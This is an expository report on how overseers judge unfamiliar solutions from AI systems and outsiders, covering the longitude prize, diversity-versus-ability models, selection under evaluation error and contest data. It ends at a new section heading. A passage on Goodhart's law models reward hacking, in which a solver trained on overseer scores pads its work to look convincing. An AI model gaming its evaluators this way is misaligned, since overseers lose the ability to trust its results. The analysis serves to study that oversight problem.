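# Unfamiliar AI solutions: when they help and when they mislead the people who judge them

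## What makes a solution unfamiliar, and how it can be judged

An AI system's solution to a problem is unfamiliar, or alien, if the overseer would have been unlikely to propose it and cannot readily follow the reasoning behind it. The overseer is the person, group or system that decides whether to accept, reward or act on what the AI produced. Such solutions matter more as AI does more of the work of research. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes settings in which the human scientist does little more than choose the objective, prompt the system and supervise it, and lists opacity among these systems' remaining faults. Long before there were computers, people had to judge work they could not have produced, and one of the best-documented cases concerns a clock.

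### The longitude prize

In the early 18th century, sailors could find their latitude but not their longitude. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method of finding longitude to within one degree of a great circle, or sixty geographical miles, £15,000 for two thirds of that distance and £20,000 for half of it (Royal Museums Greenwich, *Longitude Act*). The act did not prescribe a method, but it did set the final test, a voyage from Great Britain to the West Indies. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, treat the prize as an early case of broadcast search, which means publishing a problem openly and paying whoever submits a solution that meets stated criteria. In their account, Isaac Newton insisted that only astronomy could supply the answer, but John Harrison, an unknown Yorkshire carpenter and clockmaker, solved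 the problem with a clock.

The records don't quite support this. Royal Museums Greenwich's catalogue entry for *Copy of Sir Isaac Newton's opinion on methods for determining longitude* shows that in June 1714 Newton named a watch, the eclipses of Jupiter's satellites and the place of the Moon as ways to find longitude. He doubted the watch for a practical reason, which was that one able to keep time at sea "hath not yet been made" (quoted by Conway Morris). *Chronometers, charts, charisma* (Schaffer, 2014) adds that Newton was right to say clocks alone could never provide longitude, since a navigator also needs the local time, which comes from the sky. So the men who judged Harrison already knew the idea of a sea clock, but they could not have built his mechanism and could not at first see inside it.

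The Earth turns through 360 degrees in 24 hours, so one degree of longitude corresponds to four minutes of time. The navigator gets local time from the Sun, reads home-port time from the clock, and converts the difference into longitude. To stay within half a degree over a six-week crossing, the clock can stray by at most two minutes, or a little under three seconds a day. It can gain or lose more than that if it does so at a steady rate that the navigator knows and can subtract.

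Harrison's fourth timekeeper, a watch, made test voyages in 1761 and 1764 and stayed within the reward's limits of error on both, according to History of Information's *The British Government Provides Financial Incentive for Finding the Longitude at Sea*. The commissioners who administered the reward disputed the first result. They certified the second, from the voyage to Barbados, but did not pay in full. A new act gave Harrison half the money once he had disclosed how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. For the other half, he had to make more watches and prove them to the commissioners' satisfaction. Harrison complained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that the act specified neither the number of watches nor the trial. In August 1765 he took the watch to pieces in front of six examiners and the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne,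 who then certified that he had explained it completely, "to our entire Satisfaction". He received the balance in 1773.

Harrison thought he had been cheated, and most popular accounts agree with him. The legal article *Law and Longitude* does not: it concludes that the commissioners read the statute reasonably and had no improper bias against his method. Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Birth of the Board of Longitude*, locate the quarrel in questions of adequate testing, disclosure and replicability. That seems the fairest way to see it. One watch that works gives a navy one watch, and the commissioners wanted to know whether other workmen could make a second. (They could. Larcum Kendall built a copy, and James Cook took it to the Pacific, where he used it alongside the lunar method.)

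### Perspectives, heuristics and three kinds of distance

Jeppesen and Lakhani draw on the social scientist Scott Page to explain why an outsider might find a solution that specialists have missed. They divide problem solving into a perspective, which is how the solver represents the problem (such as the choice of coordinates or variables), and a heuristic, which is the rule the solver uses to move from one candidate solution to the next.

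Page illustrates this with two coordinate systems. Cartesian coordinates locate a point by its horizontal and vertical position, *x* and *y*; polar coordinates locate it by its distance *r* from the centre and an angle θ. A circle of radius 5 is just *r* = 5 in polar coordinates, but *x*² + *y*² = 25 in Cartesian coordinates. A rectangle is simpler in Cartesian coordinates, because its sides are lines of constant *x* or constant *y*. In polar coordinates, a vertical side at *x* = 3 becomes *r* = 3/cos θ, the horizontal sides need another formula, and the description has to switch between formulas at each corner.

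The choice also determines what a heuristic can do. Suppose a solver is looking for the best point on that circle and uses the rule "change one coordinate slightly and keep the change if it helps". The rule works in polar coordinates because changing θ moves the point along the circle. In Cartesian coordinates, every small change to *x* alone or *y* alone moves the point off the circle, so a solver using the same rule is stuck. Jeppesen and Lakhani make the general point that a perspective can define how rugged the landscape of solutions is. A problem may be hard for a whole profession because everyone in it represents the problem in the same way.

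The writer Jeff Howe describes a firm that had long failed to solve a chemical engineering problem. A physicist from outside the firm solved it by applying principles of electromagnetism.

The phrase "a novel idea from far away" conflates three quantities. Solver distance is how far the solver's field lies from the field of the problem, and here it was large, from physics to chemical engineering. Evaluator distance, which the literature on reviewers calls intellectual distance, is how far a judge's expertise lies from the content of the solution. For the same solution, it would have been large for a chemist at the firm and small for a physicist. Novelty is how far a solution departs from all existing work, whoever is judging. The principles of electromagnetism are textbook material, so the physics was old even if nobody had applied it to this problem before. Studies that find outsiders winning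 contests, such as Jeppesen and Lakhani's study of the InnoCentive platform, are evidence about solver distance and do not directly show whether reviewers can recognise novel work.

### Cultural and cognitive aliens

Even a small evaluator distance assumes that someone could understand the solution. With AI, that is no longer guaranteed. Duede and Evans (2024) distinguish two cases in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*. They call an AI a "cultural alien" if it combines experience and literature that no living scientist happens to combine, but produces hypotheses that scientists can still understand. A "cognitive" alien would produce predictions that no human scientist could understand or represent. Their example is a pattern of scientific associations in a thousand dimensions, and they suspect that such complexity would itself limit how well the prediction could be communicated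 or generalised.

Researchers have already built cultural aliens. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, built a network from published papers, linking materials, their properties and the scientists who had worked on them. A random walk through the network imitates how ideas travel, going from a property to a paper, to one of its authors, and then to a material that author once studied. If walks often connect a material with a property, a scientist is likely to try the combination soon. Of the fifty scientists the model ranked most likely to discover new thermoelectric or ferroelectric materials, 40% did so within a year.

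Sourati and Evans then reversed the model to look for materials that experts were unlikely to reach. They scored each candidate for its distance from any expert's path and for its scientific plausibility, then combined the scores using an adjustable weight that ranged from imitating the experts to avoiding them at all costs. As they moved the weight towards avoidance, the candidates became less and less likely ever to appear in a human paper, but their promise stayed strong for all except the most unfamiliar. Sourati and Evans judged this promise using separate calculations from physics and protein biology, not laboratory tests. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applies a similar split to research ideas, using one model to judge whether an idea is coherent and another to judge whether existing research communities would be likely to produce it. It reports that ordinary brainstorming by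 language models tends to yield coherent ideas that people would have had anyway.

Cognitive aliens are more speculative. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models use internal distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Part of their argument is mathematical. There are only countably many finite descriptions, but an idealised space of internal states has uncountably many possible properties, so most of those properties have no description. However, almost none of them need affect what a trained model does, and Pierucci and colleagues treat whether any do as an open empirical question. Their distinction between identifying something and interpreting it is more useful. An investigator can locate an internal pattern, switch it on and off, and measure how the model's behaviour changes, without knowing what the pattern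 means. If that is right, even a cognitive alien can be examined in some ways.

### Following, testing and proving

The oldest way to judge a solution is to check each step of its reasoning. The judge must know the subject well enough to follow, and the solver must be able to explain. This works well for cultural aliens, given patience, but by definition it fails for cognitive ones. It can also miss errors in whatever the solver and judge both take for granted. Duede and Evans argue that as scientists come to share problems, data, methods and collaborators, they understand and trust each other's work more, but their checks on one another become less independent. Scientists then feel more certain of findings that are less likely to genuinely replicate. Their example is the early decades of AI research, when the success of programs built on explicit logical rules at chess and theorem proving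 crowded out work on neural networks. Their chapter argues from earlier studies and doesn't run a new test, but if it is even partly right, the judge who finds a solution easiest to follow is not always the best one to ask.

An overseer can instead ignore the reasoning and test the results. A verifier is any procedure that does this without relying on the overseer's understanding of the solution, such as a sea trial, a laboratory measurement or a suite of software tests. It requires a trial that someone can afford to run and a criterion that people can state before they see the answer, which Jeppesen and Lakhani consider essential for putting a problem out to strangers. A test checks only what it samples. Duede and Evans recall Louis Pasteur's demonstration of his anthrax vaccine in the French countryside, where only farms that could keep to laboratory standards of cleanliness counted as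 showing that it worked. That may be good enough for a technology, since a buyer can reproduce the conditions, but not for a scientific claim to generality.

Results also need interpretation, as Maskelyne's trial of the watch at Greenwich in 1766 and 1767 showed. In the first six weeks the watch gained 11 minutes and 50 seconds. Without correction, that is an error of almost three degrees of longitude, about six times what the full prize allowed. Harrison calculated that if you subtracted a steady gain of 16.9 seconds a day, the watch stayed within the act's limits over any six weeks. He had an interest in the result, and he left out the spells of hard frost and the periods when Maskelyne had stood the watch on edge. But he was right that an evaluator should allow for a known rate, since a navigator can. Maskelyne had the readings but, according to Harrison, knew too little about mechanics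 to interpret them.

Mathematics offers a third option, a formal proof. The solver writes the argument in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. Nobody has to understand the proof, which matters in practice now that AI proves famous conjectures, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. However, the claim must be stated with complete precision, which is hard to do for most questions people care about. The check also doesn't show whether the formal statement is the one its users had in mind, or whether its assumptions hold outside mathematics. For example, one could prove that a clock of a certain design keeps time to three seconds a day under a given model of friction and heat, but it would still take a sea trial to find out whether real brass behaves like the model.

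### Two ways to be wrong

People judging a solution can approve a bad one (false acceptance) or turn down a good one (false rejection). The longitude dispute included an accusation of each kind. Maskelyne hinted in print that Harrison had wanted his reward to depend on voyages to the West Indies because the watch could pass that test whether or not the method was generally useful. Engineers would now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Harrison called Maskelyne's hint a charge of villainy and replied that Parliament, not he, had chosen the test. He complained that the commissioners kept adding conditions to avoid accepting a watch that worked.

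Overseers who try harder to avoid approving bad unfamiliar solutions will usually reject more good ones, and the reverse is also true. For example, an overseer who refuses everything unfamiliar will never approve a bad unfamiliar solution, but will lose all the good ones.

A hypothetical example shows how unfamiliar proposals can be better on average and still leave a reviewer accepting a larger share of bad ones. Suppose that 20 of every 100 familiar proposals are good, and that a reviewer misjudges one in ten of both the good and the bad. The reviewer accepts 18 good proposals and 8 bad ones. Now suppose that 30 of every 100 unfamiliar proposals are good, but that the reviewer, who knows less about them, misjudges three in ten. The reviewer accepts 21 good proposals and 21 bad ones, so half of the accepted proposals are bad. If a verifier keeps the reviewer's error rate at one in ten, the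 reviewer accepts 27 good proposals and 7 bad ones, which is more good and fewer bad than among the familiar proposals.

This arithmetic doesn't show which of these situations is typical, and a single bad acceptance may do far more harm than a missed opportunity, or far less. We need to find out when unfamiliarity raises the chance of a good solution by more than it raises the chance of a wrong verdict.

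## Models of search and selection: when distance pays and when it costs

Most formal models deal with either finding an unfamiliar solution or judging it, and take the other for granted. In the best-known model of finding, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team picked at random from a varied population of intelligent solvers outperformed a team of the best individual performers. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) lists some of what people have since used this result to support, including a diversity requirement at UCLA, a tuberculosis programme and a Supreme Court brief about the armed forces.

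### How a random team beats the best individuals

The model represents a problem as a ring of 2,000 points. Each point is a possible answer, and its height, a random number between 1 and 100, is how good that answer is. A solver is a simple program whose heuristic is an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers.

In *Diversity and Democracy*, Holman, Berger and colleagues follow one solver that starts at point 1987 with the list of step lengths (3, 8, 2). It first checks three steps ahead, but point 1990 is lower, so it stays where it is. It then checks eight steps ahead, finds that point 1995 is higher, and moves there. From 1995 all three step lengths lead to lower points, so it stops, at a height of 82. There may be far higher points elsewhere on the ring. Point 1995 is a local peak only for a solver with those three step lengths,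 and one with a 5 in its list might find a higher point at once.

A solver's ability is the average height at which it stops across all 2,000 starting points. In a team, one member climbs until it is stuck, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none can improve the answer. When Grim and colleagues rebuilt the simulation and ran it on 1,000 random rings, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best. The margin was small, but the random team won on 97.6% of the rings.

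The random team won because the best solvers on any one ring resemble each other. On the first ring that Grim and colleagues tabulate, all nine of the best solvers have step lengths 4 and 12, and together they have only five different lengths (2, 4, 5, 6 and 12). Nine solvers drawn at random have about eleven of the twelve possible lengths on average. A team stops when every point within its reach is lower, and that happens sooner with five step lengths than with eleven. Grim and colleagues also found that teams of the best performers do better when teams are small, and random teams do better when they are large.

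All the solvers in this simulation see the same ring in the same order, so they share a perspective and differ only in their heuristics. The simulation therefore doesn't test what happens when an outsider represents the problem in a new way.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It concerns a finite set of answers, a function *V* that gives the value of each, and a single best answer *B*. A solver φ takes the current answer *x* and returns an answer φ(*x*), which may be the same one. The conditions are these:

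- No solver ever makes things worse, so *V*(φ(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*), and a second turn by the same solver changes nothing, so φ(φ(*x*)) = φ(*x*).
- Every solver fails to reach *B* from at least one starting point.
- At every answer except *B*, at least one solver moves somewhere else.
- One solver has a higher average than any other.

One team consists of the best *N*₁ solvers from a random draw of *N*, with repeats allowed. A second team consists of *N*₁ solvers from a separate random draw. According to the theorem, with probability one, there are values of *N* and *N*₁ for which the second team does better than the first.

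The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is false as stated. Suppose two answers, A and B, tie for second place, and one solver moves from A to B while another moves from B to A. Some solver always moves, as the third condition requires, but neither move improves the answer. The theorem needs the extra condition that no two answers have the same value.

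Thompson's bigger complaint was that the repaired theorem has almost no content. She explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers, with solver 1 the best. Fifty rolls give a team that almost certainly includes all six solvers. The best fifty results from 10,000 rolls are almost certainly fifty copies of solver 1. The theorem's conditions make fifty copies of a solver exactly as good as one, and they guarantee that a solver working alone sometimes fails while all six together always succeed. So the theorem compares the best solver with a team that contains the best solver and five others. Page had applied it to an employer choosing two hundred people from a pool of thousands, but Thompson replied that the employer would first need many clones of each applicant.

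She also pointed out that the theorem can't explain the simulation, because the simulation breaks its conditions. In the version she reran, steps are at most 20 points long. Any solver on the second-highest point of the 2,000-point ring is therefore stuck unless the highest point is among the next 20, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred.

For her last objection, she reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. She argued that if diversity were the cause, a team built to be as diverse as possible should beat a random one. She built such teams using Hong and Page's measure of diversity, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

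Page and others replied. As Grim and colleagues summarise the exchange, the problem with ties is easy to work around, and the other objections do little damage to the way political theorists use the result. Grim and colleagues give a better answer to the objection about randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams non-randomly to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams beat the random ones by a clear margin.

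Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, does not accept the replies. He rearranges the conditions to give a version of the theorem that involves no clones or probability and can be proved in a few lines. He also shows that under the original conditions a large enough random team always contains the best solver and always agrees on the best answer, which is a reason to doubt those conditions. He asks whether you would rather have one Terence Tao working on a very hard mathematical problem or a hundred copies of him working together. Under the theorem, the other ninety-nine would add nothing. With conditions he finds more realistic, Romaniega proves a theorem of the same form in which ability beats diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, attempted a replication and concluded that the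 models give the diversity theorem no reliable support.

The critics are right about the theorem, which proves nothing about people or AI systems. The simulation has held up better. Thompson and Grim's team both reproduced it, and coverage of the available steps explains its result.

### When the best solvers are experts

On a random ring, the "best" solvers are mostly lucky. An expert should also do well on the next problem of the same kind, but when Holman and colleagues split the ring in half, a solver's performance on one half explained only 1% of the variation in performance on the other.

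Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother by giving random heights only to scattered points and joining them with straight slopes. They call the average number of steps between these points the smoothing factor. Skill on one half of a ring now carries over to the other. In Holman and colleagues' runs, performance on one half explained about 60% of the variation on the other at a smoothing factor of 1, and at least 85% at 2 or more. The winning lists also make sense, because nearly all of them contain a 1, which allows small moves uphill, and as the slopes get longer, nearly all contain a 12, which allows jumps across valleys.

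Above a smoothing factor of about 4, the teams of the best performers beat the random teams. The gap is again small (0.760 against 0.756 at a factor of 6, on a scale with a maximum of 1) but consistent. Random teams regain the lead if solvers have more methods to draw on, as happens at a smoothing factor of 8 when step lengths can go up to 24. Grim and colleagues' rough rule is that diverse teams win when the longest available step is at least three times the smoothing factor.

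So in the model, outsiders have an advantage when nobody has a skill that transfers, or when there are many more possible methods than the best performers use. An AI system that brings in methods a field has never tried might be an example of the second case, but the analogy is weak because the methods in the model are step lengths on a ring.

### Solvers who always know which answer is better

Every solver in these models can tell, without error, whether the next point is higher. An extra team member can therefore never hurt, because a bad suggestion does no harm if everyone recognises that it is bad.

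*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* (Michelini and Osorio, 2025) drops the assumption that solvers agree about which solutions are better. In its model, a research approach is a string of choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. Scientists either agree on the score of a given combination or split into camps, which is decided at random with a set probability. Each scientist changes one choice at a time, keeps changes that are improvements by their own standards, and learns from colleagues. Communities with mixed standards did best when members told each other about every approach they had explored, including those they thought worthless, because an approach one scientist rejected was sometimes useful to another. An overseer who discards an unfamiliar solution without recording it loses the chance that someone else could use it.

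Judges can disagree because their standards differ, but they also make errors, even on familiar ground. Holman and colleagues recount how Robert Hodgson slipped repeat pourings of the same wine into the judging at the California State Fair. A typical judge's scores for the same wine spanned about four points on a twenty-point scale. Only about a tenth of judges kept their ratings within one medal category, and those who did so one year were no more likely than other judges to do so the next.

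### Picking the best of a hundred

In a simple model of selection with evaluation error, an overseer has *n* candidate solutions whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The overseer sees each true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation τ, and picks the candidate with the highest observed value.

The scores have mean μ and standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The top score is on average *m* standard deviations above the mean, where *m* depends only on *n* and is about 2.51 for a hundred candidates. The expected score of the pick is therefore μ + *m*·√(σ² + τ²). On average, only a fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²) of a score's excess over the mean is real, and the rest is error. Multiplying the pick's expected excess by this fraction and adding the mean gives its expected true value, μ + *m*·σ²/√(σ² + τ²).

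Suppose that unfamiliar candidates are half a point worse on average than familiar ones but vary twice as much. (Whether solutions from distant fields really look like this is a question for the records of contests.) With a hundred candidates in each pool, the formulas give:

| Pool | μ | σ | τ | Expected score of the pick | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
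| Unfamiliar, judged fairly well | −0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| Unfamiliar, judged badly | −0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10.71 | 1.74 |

When the overseer judges fairly well, the unfamiliar pool is a much better source, even though its candidates are worse on average. The overseer needs only one very good candidate, and the pool's wide spread provides one. When the overseer's errors are large, the overseer can no longer identify that candidate. The two pools do equally well when τ is about 3.1.

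An overseer who compares raw scores will favour the worst of the three picks, because it has by far the highest score. Errors widen the spread of scores as well as hiding the true values. Poor judgement of unfamiliar work can therefore make an overseer enthusiastic about it as easily as suspicious of it.

Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for judging them better. When the overseer's judging error, τ, is 4, it would take around 550 unfamiliar candidates to match the result from 100 familiar ones. Raising the expected value of the selected unfamiliar candidate from 1.74 to 3.99 would take about two million candidates, or the original 100 with a verifier that cut τ from 4 to 1.

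### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With thirty options, it is about twice the standard deviation, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) recalculates the figures for that case after a simulation error and reports that the pattern held.

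Companies often encounter the winner's curse in A/B tests, the randomised trials they use to compare versions of a product. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the versions companies choose to launch tend to be those whose measured benefit was too high.

The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards its pool's average by the fraction σ²/(σ² + τ²). In the example, the overseer would keep 80% of the familiar pick's lead over its pool's average, but only 20% of the badly judged unfamiliar pick's. The scores of 2.80 and 10.71 then become 2.24 and 1.74, and the overseer chooses correctly. Correcting all two hundred scores and taking the highest is better still. It gives an expected true value of about 2.3, and about one pick in seven comes from the unfamiliar pool. Banning unfamiliar candidates would lose that small gain,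 and would lose much more if the overseer's judgement improved.

To shrink the scores correctly, the overseer has to know σ and τ. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, points out that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the features of a pool from all its members together. That works if there is some information about the size of the errors besides the scores themselves. A pool with σ = 2 and τ = 4 produces exactly the same spread of scores as one with σ = 4 and τ = 2, but a top score of 10.71 would be worth 1.74 in the first pool and 8.47 in the second.

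A second reviewer can help tell the two pools apart. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, their scores will have a correlation of 0.2 in the first pool and 0.8 in the second. But reviewers with the same training may make the same mistakes, and then their scores will agree because of shared errors. Duede and Evans raised this worry about scientists who share methods and data. If a verifier exists, running it on a random sample of candidates is safer.

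### Rare, large errors

Normally distributed errors do limited harm because very large ones almost never happen. But an overseer who doesn't understand the candidate solutions may be right about most of them and completely wrong about a few.

Suppose that in the unfamiliar pool with τ = 1, one candidate in a hundred also has a hidden flaw that adds 20 points to its score. A pool of a hundred has a 63% chance of containing at least one such candidate, and one of them will then almost certainly score highest. If there is only one, the pick is worth −0.5 on average, the same as a candidate chosen at random. If there are several, the overseer picks the highest-scoring of them, which is somewhat better. The expected true value of the pick falls from 3.99 to about 1.46, well below the familiar pool's 2.24. With normal errors of the same overall standard deviation, about 2.2, it would have been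 2.85. So two overseers whose errors have the same standard deviation can get very different results.

Adding candidates can even make the selected one worse. Suppose the chance of an error larger than *x* falls off only as 1/*x*². Going from a hundred candidates to ten thousand then makes the largest error about ten times as big, but raises the best true value only from 2.51 to 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. As the number of candidates grows, the selection comes to depend on error alone, and the expected true value of the selected candidate falls back to the average of the pool.

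An overseer who knows that errors like this occur can correct for them. In the example with the hidden flaw, good candidates almost never score above 10 and flawed ones almost always do, so throwing out every score above 10 and taking the best of the rest brings the expected true value back to nearly 3.99. But this means rejecting the solutions that look best, which is hard to defend to anyone who doesn't know why their scores are so high.

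### Goodhart's law

So far the errors have been unrelated to how good a candidate is. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classify the ways this happens. Their regressional form is the ordinary optimizer's curse, and their adversarial form occurs when an agent with other goals exploits the measure.

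The selection model can account for this by adding the correlation ρ between a candidate's true value and the overseer's error. The expected true value of the pick becomes μ + *m*·(σ² + ρστ)/√(σ² + τ² + 2ρστ). In the badly judged pool, with σ = 2 and τ = 4, a correlation of −0.5 makes σ² + ρστ zero. The pick is then worth −0.5, the same as a candidate chosen at random, although its expected score is still 8.19. At a correlation of −0.8, the pick is worth −2.74, and harder selection lowers its value further, to about −3.40 when the overseer chooses from a thousand candidates.

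The correlation can be negative even when the solver is honest. If the best unfamiliar ideas are also the hardest to follow, an overseer will mark them down and prefer weaker ones that are easier to understand. The same formula covers these false rejections.

Training a solver on the overseer's scores can also produce the correlation. Suppose a solver has ten hours to spend. Each hour of real work adds one point to both the solution's true value and its score, while each hour spent making the solution look convincing adds *k* points only to the score. If *k* is 0.9, a solver that maximises its score spends all ten hours on real work, and the solution is worth 10. If *k* is 1.2, it spends all ten hours making the solution look convincing, and the solution scores 12 but is worth nothing. In this second case, which is reward hacking, the overseer sees only that the score has risen by a fifth.

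Evaluator distance probably raises *k*. An overseer who can follow a solution will notice most of the padding, but one who can't must judge mostly by how convincing the solution looks. The overseer can't rely on past scores to detect the padding either, since they may have been collected when the solver was weaker and real work was still the easiest way to score well. A fresh test of the chosen solution is enough to correct ordinary selection error, because the new errors average out to zero. But if the solver was trained on the scores, a fresh test helps only if its blind spots differ from those of the old one.

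## Outsiders in innovation contests and scientists who change field

The worked examples of selection assumed that unfamiliar candidates are worse on average but vary more, so the best of them can be very good. Contest platforms have data on how outsiders actually do, because they track who solves the problems that companies post. In the best-known contest data, outsiders have a small advantage. But bibliographic databases covering millions of papers and patents show that scientists and inventors who move far from their earlier work do much worse.

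### The InnoCentive contests

InnoCentive grew out of an internet incubator at the drug company Eli Lilly and opened in June 2001. Companies used it to post research problems, most of which their own scientists had tried and failed to solve. Each company worked with InnoCentive's staff on a two- or three-page statement of the problem, the criteria for a solution, the deadline and the prize. Anyone could register and submit an answer. Solvers could not see each other's entries, and the company's scientists judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

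Jeppesen and Lakhani analysed 166 problems from 26 firms. Prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000. In all, 14,659 people opened the full statement of at least one problem, and 993 people submitted a solution. The firms paid prizes on 49 of the problems, or 29.5%.

One firm could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology found in its research, and specialists inside and outside the firm could not help. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem with methods common in her field. Another firm wanted a food-grade polymer delivery system and paid four winners, who each used a different mechanism. The winners were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, a specialist in delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

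To find out whether such cases were typical, Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed everyone who had submitted a solution. They asked each person to rate one problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it), with 4 meaning at its boundary. They got 320 usable responses, 39 of them from winners.

Solvers choose whether to enter, and whatever leads them to enter may also affect whether they win. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore used a two-stage model. The first stage estimates the chance that someone who has opened a problem will submit a solution, given the size of the prize, a few facts about the person, and whether the problem calls for laboratory results. The second estimates the chance that a submission wins, allowing for unmeasured traits that influence both steps. In their preferred version, each added point of distance raised the chance of winning by 3.3%. Being a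 woman raised it by 23.4%, though only seven of the 39 winners were women. Jeppesen and Lakhani see both results as advantages of being marginal, the first technical and the second social.

### How thin the result is

The effect of distance is significant at the 5% level in the preferred model, but only at the 10% level without gender in the model. The 3.3% figure is significant only at the 10% level. About a tenth of the respondents had worked in teams, and the survey didn't measure how far the rest of the team was from the problem. When Jeppesen and Lakhani dropped those 36 people, the *p*-value rose to 0.11. They attribute this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable because the estimate shrank by only about 8%. Still, the evidence for an outsider advantage is weak if it depends on including 36 people.

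The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Jeppesen and Lakhani describe it as a 3.3% increase in the odds, but the coefficient they report would raise the odds by at least 15%, so the figure must be in percentage points. The baseline is also strange. At the sample's average values, the published equation gives a solver about a 58% chance of winning if everyone who read a problem had submitted a solution, but only 12% of the respondents won. Under the model's estimates, the unmeasured traits that make people submit also make them less likely to win, which accounts for the gap. The raw correlation between distance and winning is 0.088, or about 1.6 percentage points for each step on the scale, and it isn't significant at the 5% level.

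The same correlation implies that winners rated their distance at about 3.3 on average and losers at about 2.8, both inside the boundary of their field. So the typical winner was a specialist working nearer the edge of their field than the typical loser.

*The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, made a stronger claim. Its abstract says that successful solvers solved problems "at the boundary or outside of their fields of expertise". The 2007 analysis used a simpler regression with 295 respondents and did not correct for who chose to enter. It estimated a gain of 10% for a problem completely outside the solver's field (*p* = 0.044). The later paper warns against taking the finding to extremes. It suggests that success may rise with distance from the solver's field and then fall, but that people far enough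 away to be less successful never enter.

Of the winners, 72.5% said they had built wholly or partly on existing solutions, their own or other people's, and losers gave similar answers. More than half of the winners said they had made major modifications. In this report's terms, solver distance was sometimes large, but novelty was usually moderate. Winners and losers differed far more clearly in effort than in distance. Winners reported spending 112 hours on average, and losers 33.

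The firms' choices may have shaped the result too. Jeppesen and Lakhani point out that a company that has exhausted its own approaches may favour a solution that looks different from those it has tried. They also think firms would probably not have chosen "outlandish" solutions they could not absorb. If so, the data contain few of the solutions that would be hardest for an overseer to judge.

### When it helps to have more entrants

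Lakhani and colleagues also found that, across 132 problems, the best predictor of whether a problem was solved was the number of different scientific interests among the people who submitted solutions (*p* = 0.002). Once they took that into account, the number of submissions made no detectable difference (*p* = 0.88). Problems were also more likely to be solved when each entrant had fewer interests. A varied group of specialists therefore had the best chance, which fits the explanation of Hong and Page's simulation, where random teams won by covering more of the available steps.

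Other contests show more directly what happens when the number of entrants changes. In TopCoder's programming competitions, entrants have 75 minutes to solve three problems, and many automated tests score their programs. TopCoder divides the entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20 people who compete mainly with each other. Some people register but don't turn up, so rooms of different sizes work on the same problem. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used this unplanned variation to compare 9,661 contests on 645 problems.

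The average score in a contest room was around 283 points, and each extra competitor lowered it by about five. People seem to try less hard when they have less chance of winning. The best score fell less, because each entrant also adds a chance of an exceptional answer. On problems that combined several areas of knowledge, adding competitors raised the best score.

Boudreau and colleagues give an example of each type. One problem, about stacking playing cards to make a bridge over the edge of a table, needed one piece of standard mathematics, and 82% of its 264 submissions were correct. The other, about basketball, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 produced a program that passed the tests, and one competitor wrote afterwards that "almost everybody solved it differently".

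Not all contestants reduce their effort. *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, a later study by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti with random assignment, found that most of 2,775 contestants did worse when they faced more rivals but that the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* gives a theoretical reason. More entrants raise the expected score of the best rival, so a strong solver has to work harder to win.

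The TopCoder studies show that a larger and more varied set of attempts helps when nobody knows which approach will work. They don't show that outsiders have an advantage, because the entrants are all programmers. Automated tests pick the winners, which in the selection model corresponds to an overseer whose judging error is close to zero.

### Distant solvers who did not choose to enter

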